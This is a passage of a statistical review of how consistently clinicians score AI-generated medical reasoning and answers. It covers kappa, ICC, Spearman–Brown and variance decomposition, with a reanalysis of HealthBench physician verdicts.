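Agreement can also change from one step to the next within a case. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on series of brain scans from the same patient, with six questions per case. Two neuroradiologists scored the answers to 60 questions from ten tumour cases on a scale from 1 to 5. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.821 overall.

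| Step | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Locating the main abnormality | 0.86 |
| Early change between scans | 0.79 |
| Character of the change | 0.94 |
| Course of the disease over time | 0.75 |
| Latest status | 0.65 |
| Final synthesis | 0.31 |

Each row rests on only ten answers, so the differences among the first four mean little. Lan and colleagues attribute the larger drop at the end to the ambiguity of a task that requires the reader to combine evidence. Another possible reason is that the models almost always failed at this task. Under the benchmark's automatic scoring, the best of the leading models passed the final synthesis in 7.1% of cases. If nearly all ten syntheses were poor, there were few real differences in quality for the neuroradiologists to agree on.

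The pooled kappa makes agreement look stronger than it was, for two reasons. It is higher than the six rows' average of 0.72 partly because both reviewers found some steps better answered than others. The weighting also penalizes small differences lightly, counting a one-point difference only a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference.

One of the neuroradiologists also rescored all 60 answers after the researchers settled the wording of the rubric, and the published agreement uses the second set of scores. The clearer rubric may have removed a real misunderstanding. But Lan and colleagues don't report the agreement from the first round, which is the better guide to how closely two reviewers would agree when they first use such a form.

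### Faults in a whole chain of thought

Some reasoning faults span several steps. For example, a model can keep returning to the same diagnoses without making a false statement, and a graph that merges repeated statements into one edge would hide the repetition. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) asked two clinicians to look for such faults in 35 maternal and child health cases. The researchers chose mostly cases in which the model had gone wrong. The clinicians could see whether an automatic evaluator had accepted the model's diagnosis.

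The table shows five of the eight items on the form. The AC1 values follow from the published counts.

| Item | Clinician 1: yes | Clinician 2: yes | Both: yes | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with automatic verdict | 26 | 33 | 26 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Overthinking | 15 | 12 | 7 | 63% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Underthinking | 13 | 3 | 1 | 60% | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Missed critical information | 3 | 1 | 0 | 89% | −0.05 | 0.87 |
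| Hallucinated finding | 2 | 0 | 0 | 94% | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Of the reasoning faults, the clinicians agreed most on overthinking (kappa 0.222). Its definition was unusually concrete, since the form asked for at least three redundant passes through the possible diagnoses and a supporting quotation. The clinicians still disagreed on 13 cases. Passes are easy to count, but a reviewer has to decide whether returning to an earlier diagnosis was redundant or sensible.

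For the rarer faults, the low kappa is more informative than the high raw agreement. For example, the clinicians flagged four cases of missed critical information in total, with no overlap.

Clinician 1 was harder than Clinician 2 on the model's reasoning but easier on its answers. Clinician 1 flagged every fault more often and gave a lower average score for clinical acceptability (3.57 out of 5, against 4.09). But Clinician 1 also disputed nine of the automatic verdicts, all of them rejections of the model's diagnosis, while Clinician 2 disputed two. A single correction for reviewer severity would therefore have increased their disagreement about either the reasoning or the answers.

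### Whole answers at two extremes

When clinicians give one score to a whole answer, published agreement ranges from almost none to almost perfect. The lowest figure comes from *Intelligence without intuition* (Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner, 2026). Three models proposed a diagnosis and then a treatment plan for each of five cases of low-back pain, and five physiotherapists scored the answers from 0 to 10. All five taught physiotherapy and had more than five years of experience.

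The ICC for the average of the five reviewers was 0.12, which corresponds to about 0.03 for a single reviewer by the standard conversion. For individual qualities, the ICC was 0.30 for relevance, 0.24 for correctness, 0.17 for completeness, 0.09 for usefulness and 0.00 for conceptual reasoning, which covered forming a hypothesis and justifying tests and treatments. Conceptual reasoning was the study's main outcome and had the most explicit scoring instructions.

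Knauer and colleagues suggest that physiotherapists lack a consensus on how to manage low-back pain and differ in their training. The physiotherapists' comments partly support this. They praised the often sensible prioritisation of tests in DeepSeek-R1's initial diagnostic plans, but also criticised sequences that seemed random or poorly prioritised.

The scores are weaker evidence of disagreement than the low ICC suggests. Every model had a median of 8 or 9 on every quality, and no score fell below 4, so the ICC may be low partly because the reasoning being scored varied little in quality. A fifth of the conceptual reasoning scores are also missing for each task, possibly because one of the five physiotherapists never scored that quality.

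At the other extreme, Harbrücker, Menge and colleagues (2026) report an ICC of 0.929 in *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*. Two models recommended treatment for 65 patients with a rare tumour of the digestive tract. Five clinicians, instructed to ignore wording, scored from 1 to 5 how closely each recommendation matched the hospital tumour board's actual decision.

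The clinicians had little to interpret. The board's recorded decisions averaged 79 characters, so a clinician mainly had to check whether a long recommendation contained the board's short decision. The recommendations also varied widely in quality, with scores across the whole scale and 45 of the 130 at 3 or lower. The ICC depends on real variation of this kind, which the low-back pain study lacked.

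The ICC of 0.929 is hard to interpret for two reasons. If two scores differed by more than a point, the clinicians discussed them to reach a consensus, and Harbrücker and colleagues don't state whether they calculated the ICC before or after these discussions. They also don't state whether it applies to one clinician's scores or to the average of five clinicians' scores. If it applies to the average, the ICC for one clinician is about 0.72, still far above 0.03.

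### Reviewers with different experience

A reviewer's experience could affect scores, but the evidence is thin. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists, with one, five and ten years of experience, scored how clinically plausible the models' reasoning was in a sample of 240 responses. Their median scores, out of 5, are below.

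| Model | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT-o3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The junior radiologist scored Grok-3 significantly higher than the other two radiologists did, and no such difference appeared for the other models. This affects the ranking, since Grok-3 has the highest median in the junior radiologist's scores but is one point behind Gemini 2.5 Pro in the mid-level radiologist's scores.

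Grok-3 also wrote by far the longest explanations, with a median of about 3,400 words on the tasks that used verbal descriptions of the scans, compared with 144 for ChatGPT-o3. A less experienced reader may mistake length for thoroughness. But there was only one radiologist at each level of experience, so a personal taste for detailed explanations would produce the same scores. The scores also don't simply rise or fall with experience, because the radiologist with the middle level of experience gave Grok-3 its lowest median score.

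Reviewers whose scores are the same on average can still disagree about which responses are good. The three radiologists gave ChatGPT-o3 the same median score, yet Zhang and colleagues found that they agreed less about its responses than about DeepSeek-R1's. Across all four models, the ICC for the radiologists' average score was 0.634, with a wide 95% confidence interval from 0.330 to 0.810.

Reviewers' experience seems to matter less when they have a fixed answer to compare with. Harbrücker and colleagues' five reviewers included two surgical residents and three senior specialists, and their agreement still reached 0.929. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, which had no fixed answer, the trainee and the senior neurologists differed more, though they also worked from different packs.

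### Does a reference answer raise agreement?

The contrast between the tumour board and the physiotherapists suggests that reviewers agree when they check an answer against a reference and disagree when they judge the quality of reasoning. The two studies also differ in specialty, range of quality and possibly the form of ICC, so the contrast doesn't prove this. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because the reviewers and texts stay the same, but they only partly support the explanation.

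In the low-back pain study, agreement was higher for correctness than for conceptual reasoning, as the explanation predicts. But agreement was highest for relevance, which has no answer key. All the values are low, and with about 45 answers, their order could easily be due to chance.

In *MamaReason*, clinicians had a reference diagnosis when they decided whether to accept an automatic evaluator's verdict, but nothing equivalent when they looked for overthinking. Agreement was slightly higher with the reference when measured by kappa (0.30 against 0.22) and much higher when measured by AC1 (0.73 against 0.29). The AC1 gap is hard to trust as evidence that the reference helped, because the clinicians could see the verdict, and two clinicians who tend to accept it will often agree without checking anything.

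The step-level studies suggest a narrower explanation, that a reference answer improves agreement to the extent that it determines the score. Lan and colleagues prepared a reference answer for all six steps, including the final synthesis, yet agreement on the synthesis was poor. Zheng and colleagues' physicians had the correct chain and still disagreed on 15% of steps. A reference can establish whether a lesion is in the stated place. But two summaries of a case can contain the same facts and differ in emphasis, and a correct chain doesn't determine how many later steps to mark down for an early error.

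A direct test would have the same clinicians score the same answers with and without a reference, and would vary the order across clinicians. None of these seven studies did this.

Scoring against a reference can also hide disagreement. Harbrücker and colleagues cite a comparison of 21 German-speaking sarcoma centres that found considerable differences between their decisions, so another hospital's board might have made different reference decisions. Of the 45 recommendations that scored 3 or lower against the board's decision, eight were fully in line with the German guideline. The five clinicians could agree almost perfectly that such a recommendation differed from the board's decision without agreeing that it was wrong.

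## Measurement theory: the parts of score variance and the effect of averaging

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, explains why averaging several reviewers' scores raises an ICC. The theory models a score as a sum of parts. Researchers estimate how much each part varies, and can use those estimates to predict how reliable the average would be with a different number of reviewers.

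### The parts of a score

When a reviewer scores a graph on a particular day, the theory splits the score like this:

score = overall mean + item + reviewer severity + reviewer-by-item + occasion

The item part is how far this graph's average score, across all the reviewers who might have scored it, lies above or below that of the average graph. The reviewer-by-item part covers only a reviewer's lasting reactions to particular graphs, such as when a lung specialist always marks down a graph that omits an alternative lung diagnosis. The occasion part covers anything that would have been different on another day.

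If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores. Researchers want to measure the item variance, and the rest is error. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (Talbot, 2017) describes the two steps of this analysis. A "G study" estimates the variance of each part from the scores already collected, and a "D study" uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs.

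In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use different names for the same errors. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) applies their terms to radiotherapy. Level noise arises when an oncologist always outlines tumours as larger than colleagues do, and pattern noise when oncologists differ over particular kinds of tumour. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which comes from tiredness or time pressure. System noise combines level and pattern noise: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

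| Part | Name in *Noise* | Scores needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | (not noise) | Several items, each scored by at least two reviewers |
| Reviewer severity | Level noise | The same reviewers on the same set of items |
| Reviewer-by-item | Pattern noise, the stable part | The same reviewers on the same items, at least twice |
| Occasion | Occasion noise | The same reviewers on the same items, at least twice |

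In most studies, each reviewer scores each graph only once, so the analysis stops at the second row and combines the last two parts into one residual term.

Having people score the same items twice separates these parts of the variance. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated how dominant strangers looked, and later rated the same faces again. Each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, while ratings from different people correlated at 0.37. Roughly 37% of the variation was therefore shared, another 25% was stable personal opinion (0.62 − 0.37), and 38% changed from one occasion to the next. The proportions may be quite different for clinicians scoring graphs, but they could be measured with the same design.

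### Three reviewers and four graphs

Suppose three reviewers score four graphs from 0 to 10.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Graph mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Graph B | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Graph C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Graph D | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Reviewer mean | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The overall mean is 6. Graph A is 2 points below it, and Reviewer 1 scores 1 point above it on average, so Reviewer 1 should have given Graph A a 5. The actual score was 6, which leaves +1 unexplained. The same subtraction for every score gives these leftovers:

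| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph A | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Graph B | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Graph C | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Graph D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three reviewers gave Graph C a 7, but their agreement was partly luck, because the lenient reviewer scored it lower than expected and the strict one scored it higher.

The next step is to turn the deviations into mean squares, using the formulas in Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*:

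graphs: 3 × (2² + 1² + 1² + 2²) / (4 − 1) = 10

reviewers: 4 × (1² + 0² + 1²) / (3 − 1) = 4

leftovers: 6 / (3 × 2) = 1

The mean square for graphs is too large to serve as the item variance, for two reasons. It counts each graph three times, once per reviewer. And even four equally good graphs would get slightly different means, because the leftovers don't cancel exactly. Its expected value is 3 × item variance + leftover variance, and the mean square for reviewers works the same way with four graphs. Solving for the variances gives:

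| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | (10 − 1) / 3 | 3.00 | 63% |
| Reviewer severity | (4 − 1) / 4 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Leftover (reviewer-by-item and occasion) | 1 | 1.00 | 21% |

The ICC for absolute agreement is the item share, 3 / 4.75 = 0.63. The ICC for consistency leaves severity out of the total, so it is 3 / 4 = 0.75. *Intraclass correlation* recommends reporting both, because a consistency figure well above the agreement figure indicates steady differences between reviewers.

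Four graphs are far too few for a real study, since a standard 95% confidence interval for the consistency figure runs from about 0.15 to 0.98. Small samples can also produce a negative estimate of item variance, when the residuals vary more than the graph means do. The medical students' ICC for comprehensiveness was slightly below zero because of such an estimate. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the usual convention and sets negative estimates to zero.

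Differences in reviewer severity are sometimes visible without this arithmetic. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) had four reviewers score how far language models recognised a user's delusions over 449 days of conversation. One reviewer averaged 2.47 and the others between 2.09 and 2.21. That reviewer's weighted kappa with each colleague was about 0.69, while the other three had kappas of 0.91 to 0.95 with one another.

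### Deriving the Spearman–Brown formula

Let V be the item variance and E the total error variance of one reviewer's score. The reliability of one reviewer is then

r = V / (V + E)

Now average k reviewers who score the same graph. The item part is the same in every score, so averaging leaves V alone. The errors differ, and if they are independent, the variance of their average is E/k. The reliability of the average is therefore

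R = V / (V + E/k) = kV / (kV + E)

Dividing the top and bottom by V + E turns V into r and E into 1 − r:

R = kr / (kr + 1 − r) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. In the small example, one reviewer's 0.63 for absolute agreement becomes 0.84 for the average of three.

Real reviewers often start much lower. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, had three psychiatrists score AI replies to mental health messages, and the pooled ICC for one psychiatrist was 0.269. The formula gives these projections:

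| Reviewers averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.424 |
| 3 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.648 |
| 10 | 0.786 |
| 11 | 0.802 |
| 25 | 0.902 |

Reaching 0.80, a common target, takes 11 reviewers, and 0.90 takes 25. The second reviewer adds 0.155 and the eleventh adds 0.016.

Published ICCs for one rater and for the average of several usually fit the formula because both are calculated from the same variance estimates, so the fit isn't evidence for the formula. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), for example, the ICC for the overall quality of a chatbot's diabetes advice was 0.154 for one clinician and 0.354 for the average of three. A test of the formula has to compare its projections with reliability calculated from actual groups of different sizes.

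Kreiter, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, compared projected with observed reliability for the marks that clinical teachers gave medical students after emergency department shifts. From the estimated variances, they projected a reliability of 0.49 for three teachers rating a student once each. Eight random samples of such ratings gave values from 0.44 to 0.51. For five teachers they projected 0.61, and the samples gave 0.49 to 0.62. The samples came from the same two years of ratings as the variance estimates, so they don't show that the projection would hold at another hospital.

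In the same data, a repeat score from the same teacher adds little reliability. About a quarter of the variance came from the students, well over half from the teachers, and only 18% from the occasion and other unexplained error. One teacher rating a student 15 times would reach a reliability of 0.29, whereas two teachers rating the student once each would reach 0.39. Rescoring is therefore a good way to measure how much reviewers waver, but a poor substitute for another reviewer if stable differences between reviewers are as large as those between these teachers.

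### How an average can hide individual disagreement

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert) reports the largest gap between two coefficients for the same scores. GPT-4o summarised 30 hospital discharge letters, and 31 clinicians scored every summary. They answered 61 yes/no questions about layout and 33 about content, and gave each summary an overall mark from 1 to 4. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36 (range 0.07 to 0.56), while the ICC was 0.945.

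Averaging across reviewers can produce a large gap between kappa and the ICC. If one clinician's reliability is 0.36, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.946 for the average of 31. Deschepper and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the large share of "yes" answers, which they argue lowers kappa and raises the ICC. But for yes/no questions, kappa and the ICC for a single reviewer are nearly the same quantity, so a surplus of "yes" answers can't push them far apart.

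They don't state which form of ICC they used. If it describes the average of all 31 clinicians, reversing the formula gives the value for one:

| Questions | Published ICC | Implied ICC for one clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and content together | 0.945 | 0.36 |
| Layout | 0.961 | 0.44 |
| Content | 0.908 | 0.24 |
| Overall mark | 0.776 | 0.10 |

The first row matches the median kappa. The content row matches another published figure, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.240 for whether a piece of content was correct. These two close matches make it very likely that the ICCs are averages.

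On the converted figures, clinicians agreed least on the overall mark, whereas Deschepper and colleagues conclude that they shared similar overall impressions and disagreed about details.

Both 0.945 and 0.36 are correct, but they apply to different uses. The 0.945 applies to someone who ranks summaries by the average verdict of 31 clinicians, and the 0.36 applies to a hospital where one doctor checks each summary. The averaged figure reveals little on its own. In the delusions study, the ICC for the average of four reviewers was 0.948, almost the same as the discharge study's, but the ICC for one reviewer was 0.82.

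A smaller panel's averaged ICC can mislead in the same way. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored diagnoses and prescriptions by AI models and doctors. The paper calls their scoring "highly reliable" based on averaged ICCs from 0.748 to 0.940. The lowest, for instructions on how to take a prescription, implies an ICC of about 0.37 for a single expert.

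### Errors that all reviewers share

Spearman–Brown assumes that reviewers err independently. If they all make the same mistake, the average makes it too. Wahid and colleagues illustrate this with three observers who all draw a tumour too small in the same place. In the equation they take from *Noise*, the mean squared error of one judgment is bias² + noise². For the average of k independent reviewers, it becomes

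bias² + noise² / k

One reviewer's error variance in the small example was 1.75. Suppose that every reviewer also overlooks the same faulty edge and so scores the graph one point too high. The mean squared error of the average score is then 2.75 with one reviewer, 1.58 with three and 1.02 with a hundred. It stays above 1 however many reviewers are added, because averaging does not remove an error they all share.

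An ICC does not detect this. It stays the same if reviewers score every graph a point too high, and it rises if they overrate only some graphs, such as those with many fluent labels, because the analysis counts any reaction that all reviewers share as a real difference between items. Kreiter and colleagues make the same point about students whose personality impresses all their teachers. A shared oversight might also explain why two students gave full marks to the liver cancer graph, which was full of loops.

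One reviewer's scores for different qualities can also agree with each other without being accurate. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) had language models fill in a depression questionnaire about people from conversations. Each model's answers were consistent with each other, with a median internal consistency of 0.91. But across rating set-ups, this consistency had a correlation of only 0.02 with how well the ratings identified people with depression. A rater that answers every question from one overall impression will look consistent even if that impression is wrong. Agreement between ratings from reworded versions of the same request predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.71.

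Extra reviewers also can't make up for too few cases. Talbot had three people score teachers' written answers to five classroom scenarios. On one of the two qualities scored, almost 60% of the variance came from how a particular teacher handled a particular scenario, and only 2% from reviewer severity. Doubling the number of scenarios would have raised reliability from 0.54 to about 0.71, while a third reviewer added little to the first two. If models, like those teachers, do well on some cases but not others, a fixed budget may be better spent on more cases than on more reviewers.

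### Crossed and split assignment

Severity need not affect a comparison between models at all. In a crossed design, every reviewer scores every model. The average score that one reviewer gives to each model is then

model X: overall mean + quality of X + severity + leftover

model Y: overall mean + quality of Y + severity + leftover

The reviewer's severity is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The reviewers don't all have to score the same graphs for this to work, as long as each scores an equal number from each model.

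In a split design, different reviewers score different models, so differences in reviewer severity affect the comparison. Suppose model X produced Graphs A and D in the small example, and model Y produced B and C. With all twelve scores, both models average 6. But if Reviewer 1 had scored only X's graphs and Reviewer 3 only Y's, X would have averaged 7.5 and Y 5. If the reviewers had swapped models, Y would have averaged 6.5 and X 5. Adding graphs wouldn't remove this bias, because the 2-point difference in severity would apply to each new graph too.

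A split design also hides the problem, because a low score could come from a strict reviewer or a weak model. Kreiter and colleagues faced a similar problem because each student had a different set of teachers. The large share of variance due to teachers therefore combines the teachers' severity with their reactions to particular students.

A crossed design removes only differences in reviewer severity. In the example, Reviewer 1 prefers X by a point, Reviewer 2 prefers Y by a point and Reviewer 3 scores them equally. These differences come from the residuals, and they cancel only because of the numbers chosen for the example. A crossed design also doesn't remove a reviewer's preference for one model's style, such as the junior radiologist may have had for Grok-3's long explanations.

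Comparing models on the same cases is a separate precaution from averaging, and it removes differences in how hard the cases are. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), two reviewers scored each simulated consultation, with an ICC of 0.57 for one reviewer and 0.73 for the average of two. The reviewers agreed more on which consultations were good than on the exact scores, so the researchers averaged each pair of scores and compared the AI with humans on matching cases. Matching also removes differences in reviewer severity, but only if the same two reviewers scored both consultations in a match.

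### Why a thousand edges are not a thousand separate items

A study that checks 1,000 edges from 20 graphs, 50 from each, gets less information than one that checks 1,000 edges from 1,000 graphs, because edges in the same graph share a patient, a source text and a run of the model. If a graph includes an invented blood test, every edge attached to that test can be wrong.

The loss depends on how alike the verdicts within a graph are. Let m be the number of edges per graph and c the correlation between verdicts on two edges from the same graph. The standard correction for clustered samples is

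effective number of edges = total edges / (1 + (m − 1)c)

For 1,000 edges in 20 graphs:

| Correlation within a graph | Effective number of edges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 505 |
| 0.05 | 290 |
| 0.10 | 169 |
| 1 | 20 |

Even a correlation too weak to notice by eye can remove most of the effective sample size. The divisor has the same form as the one in Spearman–Brown because both formulas describe averages of correlated scores. Correlation between reviewers' scores for the same graph is desirable because it reflects the graph's quality, whereas correlation between the scores of edges in the same graph means that each additional edge partly repeats information from the earlier ones.

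Patel's 1,783 edges came from 30 graphs, about 59 in each. If the edges were independent, the 1.6% rejection rate would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. With a within-graph correlation of 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 450 independent edges, and the margin would be about 1.2 points. To estimate the margin without guessing the correlation, analysts can calculate one error rate per graph or resample whole graphs instead of single edges.

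Verdicts can also cluster across graphs when reviewers repeatedly apply one disputed rule, as the annotators of the hospital discharge graphs did. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, addressed this problem in a much larger set of physicians' verdicts on AI answers, where 29,511 cases shared only 34 written criteria. Once they allowed for correlation between cases with the same criterion, neither word count nor answer length significantly predicted disagreement.

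## Statistical analysis of 60,896 physician judgements in HealthBench

Most of the studies above had between two and five reviewers, which is too few to measure how much physicians differ in how strictly they grade. HealthBench, a test of language models on 5,000 health conversations, has far more physician judgements. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide from a UK government collection of AI tests, says that 34 of the grading criteria cover critical behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, such as directing people to urgent care in an emergency.

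OpenAI also released physicians' verdicts on whether models' responses met these 34 criteria. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) says the verdicts are meant to let researchers check automatic graders. Each case is one response to one conversation, judged on one criterion as "met" or "not met". The physicians were scoring whole AI-written answers rather than graphs, but each verdict is a yes/no judgement, like accepting or rejecting an edge in a graph.

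186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, and 77.0% of the verdicts were "met". Most cases (94.1%) had verdicts from two physicians, and the rest had verdicts from three to five. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

### Severity, criteria and the residual

Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and divided the variance of the verdicts into three parts.

| Part | Variance | Share |
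|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician part is reviewer severity, and it is small. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians whose grading stood out most, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion part reflects differences in how often responses meet each criterion. It isn't disagreement, because physicians can agree completely about those differences.

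Differences in physicians' severity can still matter in a small study. A variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so two randomly chosen physicians would typically differ by about 7 points in how often they mark the same material "met". If different physicians grade each model, that gap could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

### Predicting which cases split

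In a second set of models, the outcome was whether physicians disagreed on a case. The criterion explained 3.6% to 3.9% of the variance in disagreement in the linear models and 6.9% in a logistic one. Much of that gap probably comes from the difference in scale, since logistic models tend to give higher figures for yes/no outcomes. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found the same pattern in British diabetes records.

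Small shares of variance like these can reflect sizeable differences when the outcome is yes or no. Physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, so the variance is 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.174. The criterion accounts for 3.9% of that, or 0.0068, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Physicians would therefore disagree on about 31% of cases for a criterion one standard deviation above average, and on about 14% for a criterion one standard deviation below.

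The 34 criteria had also been through a validation process that HealthBench's other criteria had not. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and found faults in the criteria written for single conversations. One criterion ended mid-sentence. In another conversation, a response could gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same advice about skipping or splitting doses of an antidepressant. Criteria like these might explain more of the disagreement than the 34 validated ones do.

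Other predictors did poorly:

- **Medical specialty.** Split rates ranged from 20.8% in family medicine to 24.1% in emergency medicine among the large specialties, and none of 300 pairwise comparisons was significant after correction.
- **Physicians' own specialty.** Judging a case in one's own field made no detectable difference. This was a weak test, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's field from the cases that physician had judged.
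- **HealthBench's labels.** Labels for the theme of the conversation and the quality under test took over part of the criterion's share but left the residual unchanged.
- **Wording of the criterion.** Physicians disagreed more when a criterion called for a value judgment, but this explained only 1.2% of the variation. The three language models that classified the wording agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.43).
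- **Text embeddings.** These are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A model that used them did no better than guessing.

Disagreement is hard to predict when each case has only two verdicts. Even if physicians as a whole are evenly divided on a case, two drawn at random will agree half the time. Many contested cases are therefore recorded as agreement, and someone who knew exactly how contested each case was would still often fail to predict whether the two physicians disagreed.

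### Agreed differences inside the residual

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as reviewer-by-item variance plus occasion variance, which would make all of it disagreement. This overstates the disagreement because their model of the verdicts has no term for the case, so the residual also includes differences between cases. The usual model, set out in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*, has a term for each item.

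Suppose one response tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't. Two physicians both mark the first response "met" and the second "not met". They agree completely, but the two responses share a criterion and a pair of physicians, so the model can only assign the difference between the responses to the residual.

The split rate gives a rough correction. When two physicians agree on a case, the variance between their verdicts is 0. When they split, the verdicts are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, and the sample variance is (0.5² + 0.5²) / (2 − 1) = 0.5. The average variance within a case is then

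0.225 × 0.5 = 0.1125

The total variance is 0.1807, so about 62% of it lies within cases. Subtracting the published parts gives a fuller breakdown:

| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | published | 0.0286 | 16% |
| Differences between cases on the same criterion | 0.1807 − 0.1125 − 0.0286 | 0.0396 | 22% |
| Reviewer severity | published | 0.0043 | 2% |
| Reviewer-by-item and occasion | 0.1125 − 0.0043 | 0.1082 | 60% |

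Roughly a quarter of the residual therefore consists of differences between cases that physicians agree about. Disagreement over particular cases is still the largest part of the variance, but its share is closer to 60% than to 82%.

The estimate treats every case as if two physicians had judged it. Larger groups are more likely to split, and weighting for group size lowers the split rate to about 22.0% and the within-case share to 61%. The estimate also assumes that physicians were assigned to cases close to randomly. If lenient physicians tended to judge the same cases as each other, some of the effect of their leniency would be counted as a difference between cases.

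The Fleiss-Cuzick estimator, a standard one for yes/no data, gives nearly the same answer, with an ICC of 0.365 for a single physician, which leaves 63.5% of the variance within cases. *Large-scale survey of prion protein genetic variability in scrapie disease-free goats* used this estimator to measure how similar goats on the same farm were. Here, cases take the place of farms.

A separate analysis also supports the split rate. *MAM-AI* (2026) used 6,853 of the same cases, all on maternal, child and reproductive health. Physicians' verdicts were 77% "met" overall and 85.2% "met" where they agreed. When two physicians split, half of their verdicts are "met", so the split rate s must satisfy 0.852 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s = 0.77, which gives about 23%.

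Borgohain and Mariathas also tried adding a term for each physician's habits in applying particular criteria. This halved the criterion's share of the variance and left the residual unchanged, which implies that these habits account for about 8% of the variance, three times as much as general severity. The figure in the last row of the table would then fall to about 52%. Discussing the criteria might reduce this kind of disagreement. But physicians judged different cases, so these apparent habits may partly reflect which cases they happened to be given.

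The ICC of 0.37 is also the right figure to compare with other studies. It is close to the ICC of 0.43 that Bedi and colleagues reported for clinicians using longer scales, so the two groups were about equally consistent. Borgohain and Mariathas instead contrast the 0.43 with their 2.4%, which is the share of variance that comes from the physicians, whereas both ICCs measure the share that comes from the items.

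These shares depend on the dataset as well as the physicians. Before any discussion, Hisada and colleagues' pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, slightly less than the 77.5% in HealthBench. Their kappa was higher, at 0.51, mainly because 48% of the final verdicts were "met", so there was more real variation to agree about. By the same calculation, about 49% of the variance lay within cases. Disagreement at this level has a large effect on scores, as two physicians' totals for the same response differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where full marks are 1.

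### Middling responses

Physicians seem to disagree most about responses that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of verdicts that were "met". Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases when that share was above 94%, and on 38.5% when it was below half.

Part of this is arithmetic, because the same verdicts determine both the quality and the disagreement. Suppose two physicians judge a response on three criteria. If all six verdicts are "met", the physicians agreed on every criterion, but if exactly three are "met", they must have disagreed on at least one.

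To reduce this overlap, Borgohain and Mariathas recalculated the quality measure without the case being predicted. Quality then explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%. Some overlap may remain because other cases from the same conversation still contribute to the measure.

The evidence that physicians agree is weaker for clearly bad responses than for clearly good ones. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree on both, but their lowest quality band covers everything below 50%, so its 38.5% split rate doesn't show that agreement rises again for the worst responses.

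### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The finding with the most practical promise concerns gaps in the conversation. Physicians had separately tagged 711 of the prompts by type of uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and irreducible uncertainty comes from real medical ambiguity. *ClinAlign* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in which a follow-up question can resolve reducible uncertainty but irreducible uncertainty needs an examination or a test.

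| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
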